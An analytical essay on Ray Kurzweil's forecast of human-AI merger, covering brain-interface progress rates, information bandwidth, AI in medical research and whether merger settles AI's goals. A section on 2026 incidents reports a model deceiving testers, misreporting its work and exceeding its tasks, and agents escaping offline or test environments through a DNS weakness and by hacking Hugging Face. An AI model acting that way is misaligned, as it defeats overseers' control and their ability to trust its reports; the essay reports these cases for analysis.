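In another example, described in The New Republic, Kurzweil was disappointed that Meta had halted work on a translator from brain waves to language, whose prototype could supposedly predict with 97% accuracy the words people were thinking. The figure appears to come from a 2020 experiment at the University of California, San Francisco, partly funded by Facebook (now Meta). The four participants, who already had electrodes on their brains because of epilepsy, read aloud from sets of 30 to 50 sentences, which the software learned to recognise. That was a good result in speech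 decoding, but the participants were speaking, and the software had few sentences to choose from.

Kurzweil also supports his record with a story about a Stanford conference in 2000, where AI experts rejected his date of 2029 for human-level AI. In *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (Science Friday, 2024), he said that about a thousand people came and that everybody agreed it would happen, but in a hundred years on average. Nine months later he recalled several hundred experts, of whom about 80% agreed. Both versions make the same main point, but their details vary too much to be used as a survey of expert opinion.

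Kurzweil's claim to be on schedule is fair for AI, but for the merger it is true only in that his 2045 date hasn't changed. The technologies that were supposed to lead to the merger are running late, so his forecast now requires the same development in less time.

He also added a new forecast that simple brain-computer interfaces will affect daily life during "the coming decade" much as smartphones do today. It will be fairly easy to check when that decade ends, in about 2034. The forecast sets a high standard, because smartphones reach most of the world's population, while the largest trials of long-term interfaces still have a few dozen participants.

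### What the reviewers objected to

Kirkus Reviews gave the book a starred review and considered its 2029 forecast plausible, "if not inevitable", while Publishers Weekly called the book a "fanciful prognosis". Longer reviews raised more specific objections.

Kean's best objection is about connecting a brain to a computer. In the book, Kurzweil recalls that IBM's Watson, the computer that beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011, correctly answered a clue about the European Parliament. But its third choice was "universal suffrage", which can't be elected and has no members. Kurzweil takes this as a sign that Watson's thinking was alien to ours. Kean asks how a person could then connect a brain to such a machine and get anything but a jumble.

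Kurzweil's design avoids part of the problem because its virtual neurons would extend the neocortex, and presumably work the way it does, rather than connect people to Watson or a chatbot. But engineers would then need to know how the neocortex works, and Kean points out that Kurzweil admits to large gaps in that knowledge, such as how much the brain does in parallel and whether a simulation has to include the chemistry inside neurons. Using today's AI instead would avoid the need for brain models, but Kean's objection would then apply.

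Kean also argues that physical things don't improve as fast as software. "There's no Moore's Law for tomatoes," he writes, and a drug that looks good in a simulation still has to be tested in living creatures. Nautilus makes a related complaint, that Kurzweil imagines progress as a straight line when the history of technology is full of detours and dead ends. This is a little unfair, because he accepts that individual projects fail, and in his talks he stresses that computing kept improving through wars and several changes of hardware. But he can cite no comparable record for nanobots, so the complaint is more serious for the merger than for computing.

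Other reviewers find Kurzweil naive about power. He writes that fears of "wealthy elites" hoarding the new abundance rest on a misunderstanding. Honigmann (2024), in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, wonders whether Kurzweil has ever met any of them. Honigmann expects each technology in the book to create losers in the short term faster than it benefits society as a whole, and sees no sign that governments are getting better at dealing with this. The New Republic's reviewer finds Kurzweil too trusting of companies and the military. The Cato Institute's reviewer, otherwise sympathetic, worries that governments will use AI to monitor and censor their own citizens.

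Kurzweil's usual answer is that technology spreads. In a talk in Barcelona in March 2025, which Alan Thompson's website reproduces in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that the smartest systems once belonged only to governments and are now available to everyone for a small subscription. This is reasonable for chatbots, because another user costs the company very little. The argument is weaker for a brain implant, which needs doctors, safety checks and possibly repairs. It also doesn't address surveillance, since a cheap service can still record what its users do.

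The New Republic doubts that the world can power so much computing without worsening the damage to ecosystems. Kurzweil told Science Friday that solar and wind energy double every four years and could therefore meet all energy needs in about ten years. That rate is too slow, because wind and solar supplied about 13% of the world's electricity in 2023 and would grow less than sixfold in ten years. They would then cover roughly three quarters of 2023's electricity, and most of the energy people use isn't electricity.

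Kurzweil has thought more about whether people will want the merger. When people tell him they would never connect their brains to the cloud, he replies that twenty years ago they didn't expect to carry phones everywhere either. In Time's 2024 profile, he adds that people generally want to be smarter and that nobody would choose to go back to the intelligence of a lesser animal.

The comparison with phones is a useful warning against trusting what people say about a product they have never tried. But Kurzweil exaggerates when he says that very few people had phones in 2005, because there were already about two billion mobile subscriptions. Phones also carry little medical risk, and a dissatisfied owner can easily stop using one. Kurzweil seems to recognise the difficulty, since the Cato Institute's review quotes him asking whether "psychological and cultural forces" will make people more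 conservative about such choices.

### How the merger would happen, according to his interviews

Since the book came out, Kurzweil has kept his dates but become vaguer about the device. In June 2024 he told Science Friday that people would connect their brains to the cloud wirelessly, and agreed that he meant a brain-computer interface. He said it would feel like thinking does now, except that the thoughts would be deeper and nobody would have to wait while typing a question.

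In October 2024 Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's co-founder at Singularity University, asked him why the Singularity would take until 2045 if AI reaches human level in 2029 and keeps improving quickly. Kurzweil answered that machines better than people would be remarkable, but that the Singularity requires people to merge with them. He expected "the future version of Neuralink" to let them do so, followed by nanorobots "much more expansive than Neuralink or Synchron today". He also rejected the idea that AI would improve itself so quickly that the Singularity would arrive almost at once.

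This answer is consistent with the 2024 definition, and it explains why Kurzweil has kept the 2045 date even though other people's forecasts for AI have moved closer. But it doesn't explain why the merger should take until 2045 rather than 2060. In 2005 he derived the date from the growth of computing hardware. If the date now depends on interfaces, he needs an estimate of how fast interfaces improve, and he didn't give Diamandis one.

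Kurzweil described what the merger has to achieve. Looking something up on a computer takes five or ten seconds, he told Diamandis, and feels like consulting somebody else. In Barcelona he said that by the 2030s people won't know whether an answer came from their biological brain or from the AI connected to it. Not being able to tell the difference would be a good test of whether the merger has happened. Today's phones and chatbots fail it, and so do implants, whose users see the computer's output on a screen or hear it from a speaker.

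Some of his other remarks set a much lower standard for merger. In the same talk, he said that smartphones already extend our brains and named virtual reality as one way AI would go "inside us". He still predicted the direct connection for the 2030s because "we are not quite there yet".

Kurzweil went further in an interview from about 2025, according to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, a summary written by an AI and edited by people. Asked whether the merger would require surgery like Neuralink's, he replied, "It's not going to require surgery," and added that "you won't have to wear anything". According to the summary, he saw Neuralink as valuable for people who have trouble communicating, but suggested that most people would connect in less invasive ways, possibly through virtual reality or devices that detect brain activity from outside the head.

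Kurzweil has expected since 1999 that nanobots would reach the brain through the capillaries, and injecting them isn't surgery in the ordinary sense, so the part about surgery is not new. A merger through virtual reality and external sensors would be a new and weaker forecast. Virtual reality sends information through the eyes and ears, as books and telephones do. Scalp sensors record the blurred activity of millions of neurons at once and can't put anything into the brain. Neither would give a person virtual neurons, so if Kurzweil counted them as the merger, he could claim success in the 2030s without the connection his 2024 definition requires. But the summary may have lost some of his meaning, so it is weak evidence that he has lowered his standard.

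Kurzweil's decision to begin advising Subsense in September 2026 suggests that he still wants a direct connection to the brain. The company plans to put particles inside the brain without surgery, but users would have to wear a cap.

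## Why AI advanced faster than brain interfaces, and whether AI can close the gap

AI developers can test an idea in hours on data they already have, while implant makers have to operate on someone and then wait. Brain interfaces do improve exponentially by at least one measure, the number of neurons researchers can record at once, but that number takes several years to double. At the best-known estimate of that rate, an implant with a million electrodes is about 73 years away. AI could shorten the wait, though so far it has sped up the design of medical products far more than human trials.

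### Software, surgery and money

Neuralink could revise its software faster than its implants. After the implant's electrode threads pulled back from Noland Arbaugh's brain, engineers could change the software within weeks, but they couldn't put the threads back. To try a different way of inserting them, the company needed a second participant, who received his implant about six months after the first.

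A language model is software, so its developers can copy it, change one thing and run both versions on the same test that day, and a version that fails harms nobody. An implant maker usually starts with animals, then asks a regulator for permission to operate on a few people, and then follows them for years. BrainGate took 17 years to implant its first 14 participants. Some of this waiting is hard to avoid, because the surest way to find out whether an implant works for ten years is to leave one in a person for that long. Engineers can age a device quickly by soaking it in hot salt water, but this doesn't reproduce the scar tissue that can form around an implant in the brain.

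AI developers also started with far better data. People had already written trillions of words for other purposes, and developers only had to collect them. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, each a word or part of one. Recordings from inside the human brain, by contrast, can be made only where a surgeon has implanted electrodes.

Neuralink's 50,000 hours of recordings would come to about nine trillion spike counts, if spikes were counted 50 times a second on each of 1,024 electrodes. But the recordings come from a few dozen people at most, nearly all from the motor cortex, and the counts change little from one moment to the next. Each person's electrodes also sit beside different neurons, so engineers have to adjust the decoder for every new brain. Data for writing to the brain are even scarcer, because nobody produces them in daily life. For every example, an experimenter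 has to stimulate a volunteer's brain and find out what the volunteer felt or did.

Investors have put much more money into AI. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) lists the largest recent sums for brain interfaces: $650 million for Neuralink in June 2025, $200 million for Synchron that November, and $252 million for Merge Labs, a new company that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. Together they total $1.1 billion, which would have covered less than two days of spending on AI chips at the end of 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that spending had reached $60 billion a quarter. The total leaves out research grants and older implant makers, but adding them wouldn't come close to making up the difference.

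Funding is partly a result of fast progress as well as a cause of it. A company can sell access to a new AI model within weeks of finishing it, and the income helps pay for the next one. No company in the United States yet sells a permanent implant for controlling a computer.

### How fast neural recording has grown

Kurzweil gave Diamandis no estimate of how fast interfaces improve, but neuroscientists had already published a relevant one. In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, Stevenson and Kording (2011) examined 56 studies from about five decades and found that the largest number of neurons recorded at once had grown roughly exponentially, doubling every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4.

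Stevenson and Kording predicted that researchers would be recording about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years. Musacchio (2026) reports in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* that this has largely come true. Laboratories now routinely record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, often with Neuropixels probes, which are thin silicon needles with thousands of tiny electrodes. Kurzweil is therefore right that this technology improves exponentially, but it improves much more slowly than computing.

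Later estimates show faster growth. Stevenson revised the doubling time to 6 years, and xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a post on a neuroscience blog, fitted new curves to a larger set of electrode recordings. A steady exponential curve gave a doubling time of 4.5 years. A curve with accelerating growth fitted the early decades better and gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years. This result supports Kurzweil, who claims the same kind of acceleration for computing. But it depends on the method, because the blog's models give extra weight to the largest recordings. Stevenson then redid the analysis with slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years.

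A rough calculation supports the faster estimates. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (2013) put the capacity of electrode arrays at about 250 neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues put it at several thousand in 2025. If "several thousand" means 2,500 to 5,000, capacity doubled every 2.8 to 3.6 years.

At a constant rate, the time needed to reach a target is

years = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present)

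Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. Reaching a million, about the number of nerve fibres that run from one eye to the brain, would take 9.93 doublings, or about 73 years at 7.4 years per doubling.

| Doubling time | Basis | Years from 1,024 to a million | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording | 73 | 2100 |
| 6 years | Stevenson's revision | 60 | 2086 |
| 4.5 years | xcorr, steady growth | 45 | 2071 |
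| 3.6 years | xcorr, current rate on the accelerating curve | 36 | 2062 |
| 2 years | Roughly the rate for optical methods | 20 | 2046 |
| 1 year | The rate Kurzweil gave for information technology in 2005 | 10 | 2036 |

If growth keeps accelerating, the 36 years in the fourth row is too long. On that assumption, xcorr projects recordings of a million neurons by 2045, the year Kurzweil forecasts for the Singularity. But most of the records were set in laboratory animals, and devices that people can live with lag behind. BrainGate's first participant had about 100 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's had 1,024 in 2024, a doubling about every six years. Two devices are too few to establish a trend, so the next tenfold increase could take more or less than 20 years.

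The number of electrodes would have to double every 1.9 years from now on to reach a million by the end of 2045. To reach a million by the end of the 2030s, when Kurzweil expects people to be thinking partly in the cloud, it would have to double every sixteen months, the same rate he now gives for the price-performance of computing.

### Why electrodes are not neurons

Stevenson and Kording counted neurons, while companies advertise electrodes or channels, and the two numbers can differ widely. An electrode in the cortex picks up signals from several nearby neurons, and one neuron often appears on several neighbouring electrodes, so software has to work out which spikes came from which neuron. Some electrodes pick up no usable signal, as happened with Arbaugh's implant. A Neuropixels probe has thousands of recording sites, but its electronics can read only hundreds of them at once.

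Counts of neurons are not always comparable either. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) warns that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have multiplied. In one experiment with young zebrafish, a microscope imaged about 100,000 neurons, but only once every 1.25 seconds, far too slowly to see individual spikes. Optical methods also need neurons that light up when active, which usually means adding a gene, and imaging is easier in zebrafish larvae because they are transparent. The short doubling time for optical recording is therefore a poor guide to what surgeons will soon be able to implant in people.

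Recording more neurons also brings diminishing returns. Stevenson and Kording tested how well they could predict one neuron's spikes from the activity of others, and accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the number of recorded neurons doubled. If decoders behaved the same way, exponential growth in recorded neurons would produce only linear growth in performance. The test covered a tiny sample of each brain and didn't involve reading anyone's intentions, so this is only suggestive. But progress in cursor control fits the pattern. Neuralink's implant has at least five times as many electrodes as the BrainGate participants had in 2017, while the best score has roughly tripled, partly because of better software.

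Even a million electrodes, each recording one neuron, would sample about one in 86,000 of the brain's neurons. That may be enough for some purposes, depending on what information the connection has to carry.

### How much information people can use

People act on surprisingly little information, according to Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A very good typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces

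2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second.

Other tasks give similar results. A world-class blindfold Rubik's cube solver studies the cube for about 5.5 seconds, then solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the solver takes in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. Solving the cube takes about as long as studying it, which suggests that hand speed isn't the limit. Champions at memorising cards reach 18 bits per second, and those who memorise binary digits reach 5. The figure of 10 is approximate, and Zheng and Meister's table also gives 39 for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects. By comparison, the eye's light-sensitive cells can transmit more than a billion bits per second.

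Elon Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term purpose is a high-bandwidth link to AI, because he thinks fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister call this belief an illusion. People feel as if they were having many thoughts at once because they could have any one of them in the next second. Zheng and Meister predict that even with a direct link, Musk would communicate at about 10 bits per second, a rate he could already reach by telephone.

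If they are right, implants are already approaching the limit. By the typist's formula, Casey Harrell's 56 words a minute equal 4.7 bits per second, and Neuralink's goal of 140 words a minute would equal about 12. Neuralink's best cursor score is 11.32 bits per second. The two measures aren't identical, but both depend on how many alternatives a person chooses between and how quickly. Further progress might make implants more reliable and less tiring without letting anyone express thoughts much faster than a good speaker.

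Several scientists accept the finding for deliberate thought but dispute how far it extends:

- Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Even so, Zimmer (2024) quotes Sauerbrei calling the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".
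- Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and fixed tasks. A faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist, and nobody has measured it.
- Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argues that a slow output can still require a detailed recording. A licence plate has only a few characters, but a camera with eight pixels couldn't read one. Matt Angle runs Paradromics, which sells the idea of high-bandwidth implants, but the argument is sound, and Jiang makes a similar one.

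Angle also argues that people value experience as well as information. In his example, a player throws a basketball into one hoop after seeing a picture of a cat and into the other after seeing a dog. Each picture requires a one-bit decision, but an assistant that announced "cat" and threw the ball would spoil the game. Zheng and Meister suggest that blind people could have a computer describe their surroundings. That is a poor substitute for someone who wants to see a child's face again. Results from the PRIMA retinal implant, published after their paper, also make their dismissal of such devices look too harsh.

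### What Kurzweil's link would have to carry

Kurzweil describes the merger in two ways that need very different connections. If the aim is to ask the cloud a question and get an answer without typing, a few dozen bits per second in each direction would probably be enough. A reader already takes in 28 to 45 bits per second. The link would save a few seconds per question, but nearly all the benefit would come from the quality of the answers, which a phone can already deliver.

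Adding layers to the neocortex would be much harder, because the new layers would have to exchange signals with the rest of the brain while a thought was still forming. Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, the same rate as a person's entire behaviour. A million neurons would therefore send about 10 million bits per second, which an ordinary home internet connection can handle. A radio could carry that much data, so the difficulty is making contact with the neurons.

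Nobody knows how many electrodes a link between the brain and the cloud would need. One possible comparison is the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. When surgeons cut it to treat severe epilepsy, the halves largely stop sharing what they perceive, although sparing part of the bundle can preserve much of this sharing. If a link to the cloud needed as many connections, Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes would be 17.6 doublings short. Closing that gap would take 130 years if the number doubled every 7.4 years, or 18 years if it doubled every year. Kurzweil's artificial layers might need far fewer connections, particularly if the brain learned to use them.

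Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that neural engineering might be unable to bypass the limit on conscious thought. Kurzweil could answer that the extra thinking would happen in the cloud, where thousands of lines of thought can run in parallel. But Zheng and Meister find that people follow only one line of thought at a time, and nobody knows why. Unless that changed, the biological part of a merged person would learn the cloud's results about as slowly as a reader does.

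### The case that AI will speed up interfaces

Optimists expect AI to change these rates. It already improves existing implants by correcting errors in decoded speech and cutting the time some Neuralink users spend on calibration. Better decoders can also make weak signals useful. The MindEye project trained AI to reconstruct the pictures people were looking at from MRI scans of their brains. Those scans are far too coarse to show single neurons, so decoding some kinds of mental content may not require a million electrodes.

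A more ambitious argument is that AI will take over much of the research. In an October 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He thinks a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, many of them new tools for measuring or changing cells, and that a much larger number of capable researchers would find them faster. Brain interfaces depend heavily on such tools. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs and agreed to help it with AI models for science and other research tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*.

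New methods could also avoid the trends in the table, which may not apply to devices without electrodes. Merge Labs wants to connect to neurons with molecules and send and receive signals by ultrasound, without putting an implant into brain tissue. It hasn't published a full design, but work by one co-founder, the Caltech researcher Mikhail Shapiro, suggests a possible approach. He has engineered cells to make gas-filled protein shells that show up on ultrasound. Neurons would first need the genes for such molecules, so the method might replace brain surgery with gene therapy, which doctors can't easily reverse. Merge says it is thinking "in decades rather than years".

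Other companies use ultrasound to track blood flow in the brain, because active neurons receive more blood. Constantin (2026) reports in *The pieces are finally in place* that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million to read the brain without surgery, using this or a related ultrasound method. In June, Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presented a detailed three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the skull. Aleph says ultrasound could record a million separate points throughout the brain, each less than a millimetre across.

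That would greatly improve coverage, but a point of that size can still contain thousands of neurons. Blood flow also peaks several seconds after the neurons fire, while the delay Kurzweil wants the merger to remove is only five to ten seconds. Measuring blood flow doesn't send any information into the brain. Aleph's image shows the vessels themselves, so the company still has to show that it can follow a person's thoughts through an intact skull.

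### Interfaces made of living neurons

Science Corporation, the company behind PRIMA, wants to add neurons instead of wires. Its paper *Biohybrid neural interfaces* argues that tissue damage from electrodes becomes a serious problem as the number of electrodes grows. Killing 10,000 cells to record from 1,000 might be worthwhile for a badly injured patient, but at the same ratio, recording from a million neurons would kill ten million cells.

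The company grows neurons from stem cells and places them in an electronic device on the brain's surface. The cell bodies stay in the device, while their fibres grow into the brain and connect with neurons there. Pulses of light make the added neurons fire, and these neurons pass the signal on chemically, as ordinary neurons do. Because each one forms many connections, a million added neurons could reach a large number of the brain's own cells. An electrode from the 1990s used a similar idea. It was a small glass cone containing chemicals that encouraged the patient's neurons to grow into it.

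This is probably the most promising answer to the limits of electrodes, and it suits the merger well because it could both read from and write to the brain. But it is still at an early stage. Mynet's *Beyne 'çip' değil 'nöron' yerleştirilecek* reports that the company showed in 2024 that it could safely implant the device in mice and use it to stimulate their brains. The first human test will use a sensor with 520 electrodes and no living neurons, in patients who need major brain surgery anyway. Murat Günel, the Yale neurosurgeon advising the company, called it optimistic to expect even that test to start in 2027. Adding living neurons would then raise further questions, such as whether the immune system attacks them and whether they form unwanted connections.

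On 17 November 2026, Neuralink received a US patent on a similar idea, an interface made of neurons that grow from the surface of the cortex into the brain. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) notes that the twelve inventors include Max Hodak and Alan Mardinly, who left to found Science Corporation in 2021. The patent suggests that Neuralink took the limits of its threads seriously years ago, but a patent doesn't require a device that works in people.

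### What AI has and hasn't sped up in medicine

By 2026, AI had accelerated the parts of medical research that scientists can do on a computer. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape in minutes or hours, while finding it by experiment can take months or years. By 2022 its public database held more than 200 million predictions. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and had a candidate in about 18 months instead of the usual several years.

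The human trials took much longer. Insilico published results from 71 patients in 2025, more than four years after choosing the molecule, and the drug was still not on sale in December 2026. AI hasn't clearly made drugs more likely to work, either. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. About 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug seems to help. That is close to the historical average, though only a handful of the molecules had got that far.

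AI software for reading medical scans has reached doctors much faster than brain implants have. By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for medical imaging. Developers can often test such software on scans that hospitals already have. Makers of a new brain implant have no such archive, and no simulated brain is good enough to replace a volunteer.

If a new generation of implants takes five years of design and laboratory work and five years of human trials, AI that made the first stage ten times faster would cut the total from ten years to five and a half. The same proportional saving would cut Stevenson and Kording's doubling time from 7.4 years to about 4, and a million electrodes would still be 40 years away. Even instant design would only halve the total. Reaching a million by 2045 would require progress almost four times as fast as that historical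 rate, so the trials would also have to become shorter, or each generation would have to bring a much larger improvement.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most treatments barely work. When the benefit is large, regulators can move quickly, as they did with the Covid-19 vaccines, which went from design to authorisation in less than a year. A large benefit could well speed up approval of an implant that restores speech, since a few patients are enough to demonstrate it. The argument applies much less to an implant for healthy people. Vaccine trials enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers within months because an injection takes seconds, and researchers could soon tell from infections who was protected. An implant that makes a healthy person slightly quicker at consulting an AI offers a small benefit at first, and regulators would want to know what it does to a brain after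 many years.

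## Whether merger can still answer the question of AI's goals

Kurzweil also offers the merger as an answer to people who fear AI, arguing that AI will not turn against people if it becomes part of them. But he predicts that AI will reach human level before it is connected to anyone's brain, so developers have to make separate AI systems safe first. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a new model because it did not meet the company's safety standards.

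### The argument in steps

TechSpot quotes Kurzweil as saying, "It is not going to be us versus AI: AI is going inside ourselves." In the 2024 book, as quoted by Nautilus, he writes that people will absorb AI into themselves, so that "it is we who will be doing those things". He made the same claim in 2005, writing that AI would reflect human values "because it will be us".

Kurzweil doesn't set the argument out formally, but it seems to run like this:

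1. Advanced AI will be joined to human minds.
2. An AI that is joined to a person's mind is part of that person.
3. A part of a person shares that person's values.
4. So there will be no separate AI whose benevolence is in doubt.

The conclusion follows only if all advanced AI is joined to people before any of it becomes dangerous. A single powerful system outside anyone's mind would raise the question of AI's goals again.

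In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that there would be no absolute protection against strong AI. His main strategy was to encourage liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society, so that AI would pick up those values. He admitted that this sounded vague and was not foolproof. He also expected merged intelligence to give way eventually to intelligence with no biological part, and could only hope that human values would still influence it. Even a successful merger might therefore protect people for only a limited time.

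His reasons have also changed. In 2005 he wrote that AI would be part of both civilisation's infrastructure and people's bodies and brains. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an article adapted from the new book, Kurzweil (2024) repeats that AI will be "us" but mentions only the infrastructure. He argues that people will build AI to solve human problems, and that each step towards superintelligence will have to succeed in the market.

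This version doesn't need implants, but it changes what "us" means, because a person's brain mostly serves that person, while an economy also serves fraudsters and armies. Kurzweil acknowledges part of this problem in the article, warning that military powers will be tempted into an arms race and may neglect safety. He urges researchers to make AI "safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. That work would be unnecessary if merger guaranteed good goals.

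### AI arrives before the merger

The argument was stronger under Kurzweil's original timetable. He expected implants to spread among healthy people in the 2020s, and the 2005 book describes people in that decade with software running in their bodies and brains. Human-level AI would then have arrived when many people were already partly joined to machines.

On the new timetable, AI reaches human level in 2029, and brain-computer interfaces do not begin to add to people's decision-making until the 2030s. Even if both dates are right, human-level AI will probably exist for several years before it is part of most people's thinking. If the number of electrodes in implants keeps growing at its historical rate, the gap will last for decades.

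Even if a few years are a short time, as Kurzweil could reply, merger can't be the reason to trust the AI that comes before it. He expects superhuman AI to help design the interfaces that will make merger possible, so people would have to trust a separate AI's work before they let the resulting device into their brains. An AI with bad goals could sabotage the device or do harm in some other way first.

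### How separate AI systems behaved in 2026

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 to do complex work in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex with little human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some of them did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back for instructions.

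Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives a likely reason. OpenAI had reduced what it calls model laziness, the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority. A system can ignore a user's limits because it tries too hard to finish its task, so this doesn't show that Astra had hidden goals, though the user has to deal with the result either way.

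The other case involved an unnamed research model that OpenAI was training on 20 September. The model was supposed to work offline, but it exploited a weakness in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training, testing and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added precautions.

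A more serious breach had occurred earlier in the year. Seetharaman reports that agents created by OpenAI broke out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI says it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation, monitoring and alignment training.

One of these cases fits Kurzweil's view that developers have strong incentives to make AI beneficial. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer did, and it gave up a planned release because of them. But the market offers less protection during training, when a model has no customers, and both of the other incidents happened before release. In all three cases, an AI system acted separately from any human mind, which merger was supposed to prevent.

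### Why Bostrom expected machines to win

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence. He gave several reasons:

- Surgery is risky. Electrodes can move or cause infections and bleeding, and in one study people with implants for Parkinson's disease did worse than a comparison group on tests of verbal fluency and memory. Patients may accept such risks, but healthy people would want a very large benefit in return.
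- People can already get most of the benefits through their eyes and hands. The retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very good at making sense of them.
- More input would not help much unless the rest of the brain could process it faster. That would require replacing most of the brain's functions with a machine, which would amount to building human-level AI. Once engineers had such a machine, they would have no need to put it inside a skull.
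- Brains don't share a file format. According to *SRG 4*, an online reading group's notes on the book, Bostrom thought that downloading thoughts from one brain to another was infeasible because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

Evidence since 2014 mostly supports him. The BrainGate trial's fairly good safety record somewhat weakens his medical objection, but Zheng and Meister's finding that people act on only a tiny fraction of what their eyes take in strengthens his point about processing. Decoders cope with differences between brains, but engineers have to adjust them for each person.

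But Bostrom's argument is about which technology will become superintelligent first, and doesn't show that a merged person would be dangerous. Someone could accept all of it and still hope that people will merge with AI once it is safe.

### Would a merged person keep human goals?

Kurzweil assumes that whatever merges with a person will serve that person's values, but a medical case gives reason to doubt this. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues in the Netherlands described a man with severe Parkinson's disease whose deep brain stimulator let him move but made him manic. With the stimulator off, he could think clearly but was bedridden. His doctors asked him to decide on his treatment while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

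The stimulator had no goals and sent only repetitive pulses, yet it changed how the man behaved and what he wanted. An AI that exchanged detailed signals with the neocortex could presumably change both much more precisely, whether or not anyone intended it to. The man's doctors could switch his device off and ask him what he thought, which would be much harder with someone who did most of their thinking in the cloud.

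By Kurzweil's own standard, a merger succeeds when people can't tell the AI's answers from their own, which would make bad answers harder to catch. Someone who reads a chatbot's bad advice on a screen can recognise it as the chatbot's and ignore it, but a merged person would experience the same advice as their own idea and have less reason to question it.

The relative size of the human and artificial parts also matters. In the *SRG 4* discussion, one participant suggested that teams of people and AI could become superintelligent while keeping AI under control. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Kurzweil expects the artificial part of a mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part from the beginning. In his 2024 article, he asks where human decision-making will be once thought is largely nonbiological, and uses the question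 to argue against relying on a sharp line between humans and AI. But if that question has no clear answer, no one can be confident that human values are guiding the decisions.

Even if the biological part did stay in charge, the merger might not include everyone. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, answered the claim that AI "will be us" by asking, "But which of us?" In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) expected the wealthy and powerful to be enhanced first and to decide whether anyone else could be. Without regulation, he thought, some people would end up further above others in intelligence than people now are above their pets, and the smarter ones would still have their competitive instincts.

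Hibbard also pointed out that nuclear weapons are built and controlled by "us", and nobody considers that a good reason to leave them unregulated. This is the best short reply to Kurzweil, because it holds even if the merger happens exactly as he describes. Kurzweil's own behaviour also supports Hibbard's point. The same month, he and the computer scientist Bill Joy had objected in *The New York Times* to publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, so he did not favour openness for every dangerous technology.

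### Musk's case for Neuralink

Elon Musk, who takes the opposite view of the danger, said in 2014 that AI could be humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Business Insider's *KURZWEIL*. Two years later he co-founded Neuralink, partly in response to that threat. Musk presents merger as a defence that somebody has to build in time, whereas Kurzweil expects it to happen because people will want to be smarter.

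Musk told the blogger Tim Urban in 2017 that he worried most about a very powerful AI controlled by a few people or by nobody. He argued that if billions of people had fast connections to AI, it would act as an extension of their combined will, and no single group could dominate the rest. At a Neuralink presentation in 2019, he said that even a harmless superintelligence would leave people behind unless they had the option of merging with it.

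Musk is right that a world where many people control powerful AI could be safer from tyranny than one where a few do. Kurzweil's 2024 article ends with a similar hope. But spreading access to AI doesn't require implants. A company can give millions of people a chatbot in a day, while every Neuralink user needs brain surgery. If implants gave their users a large advantage, the first people to get them would gain power over everyone else, at least for a while.

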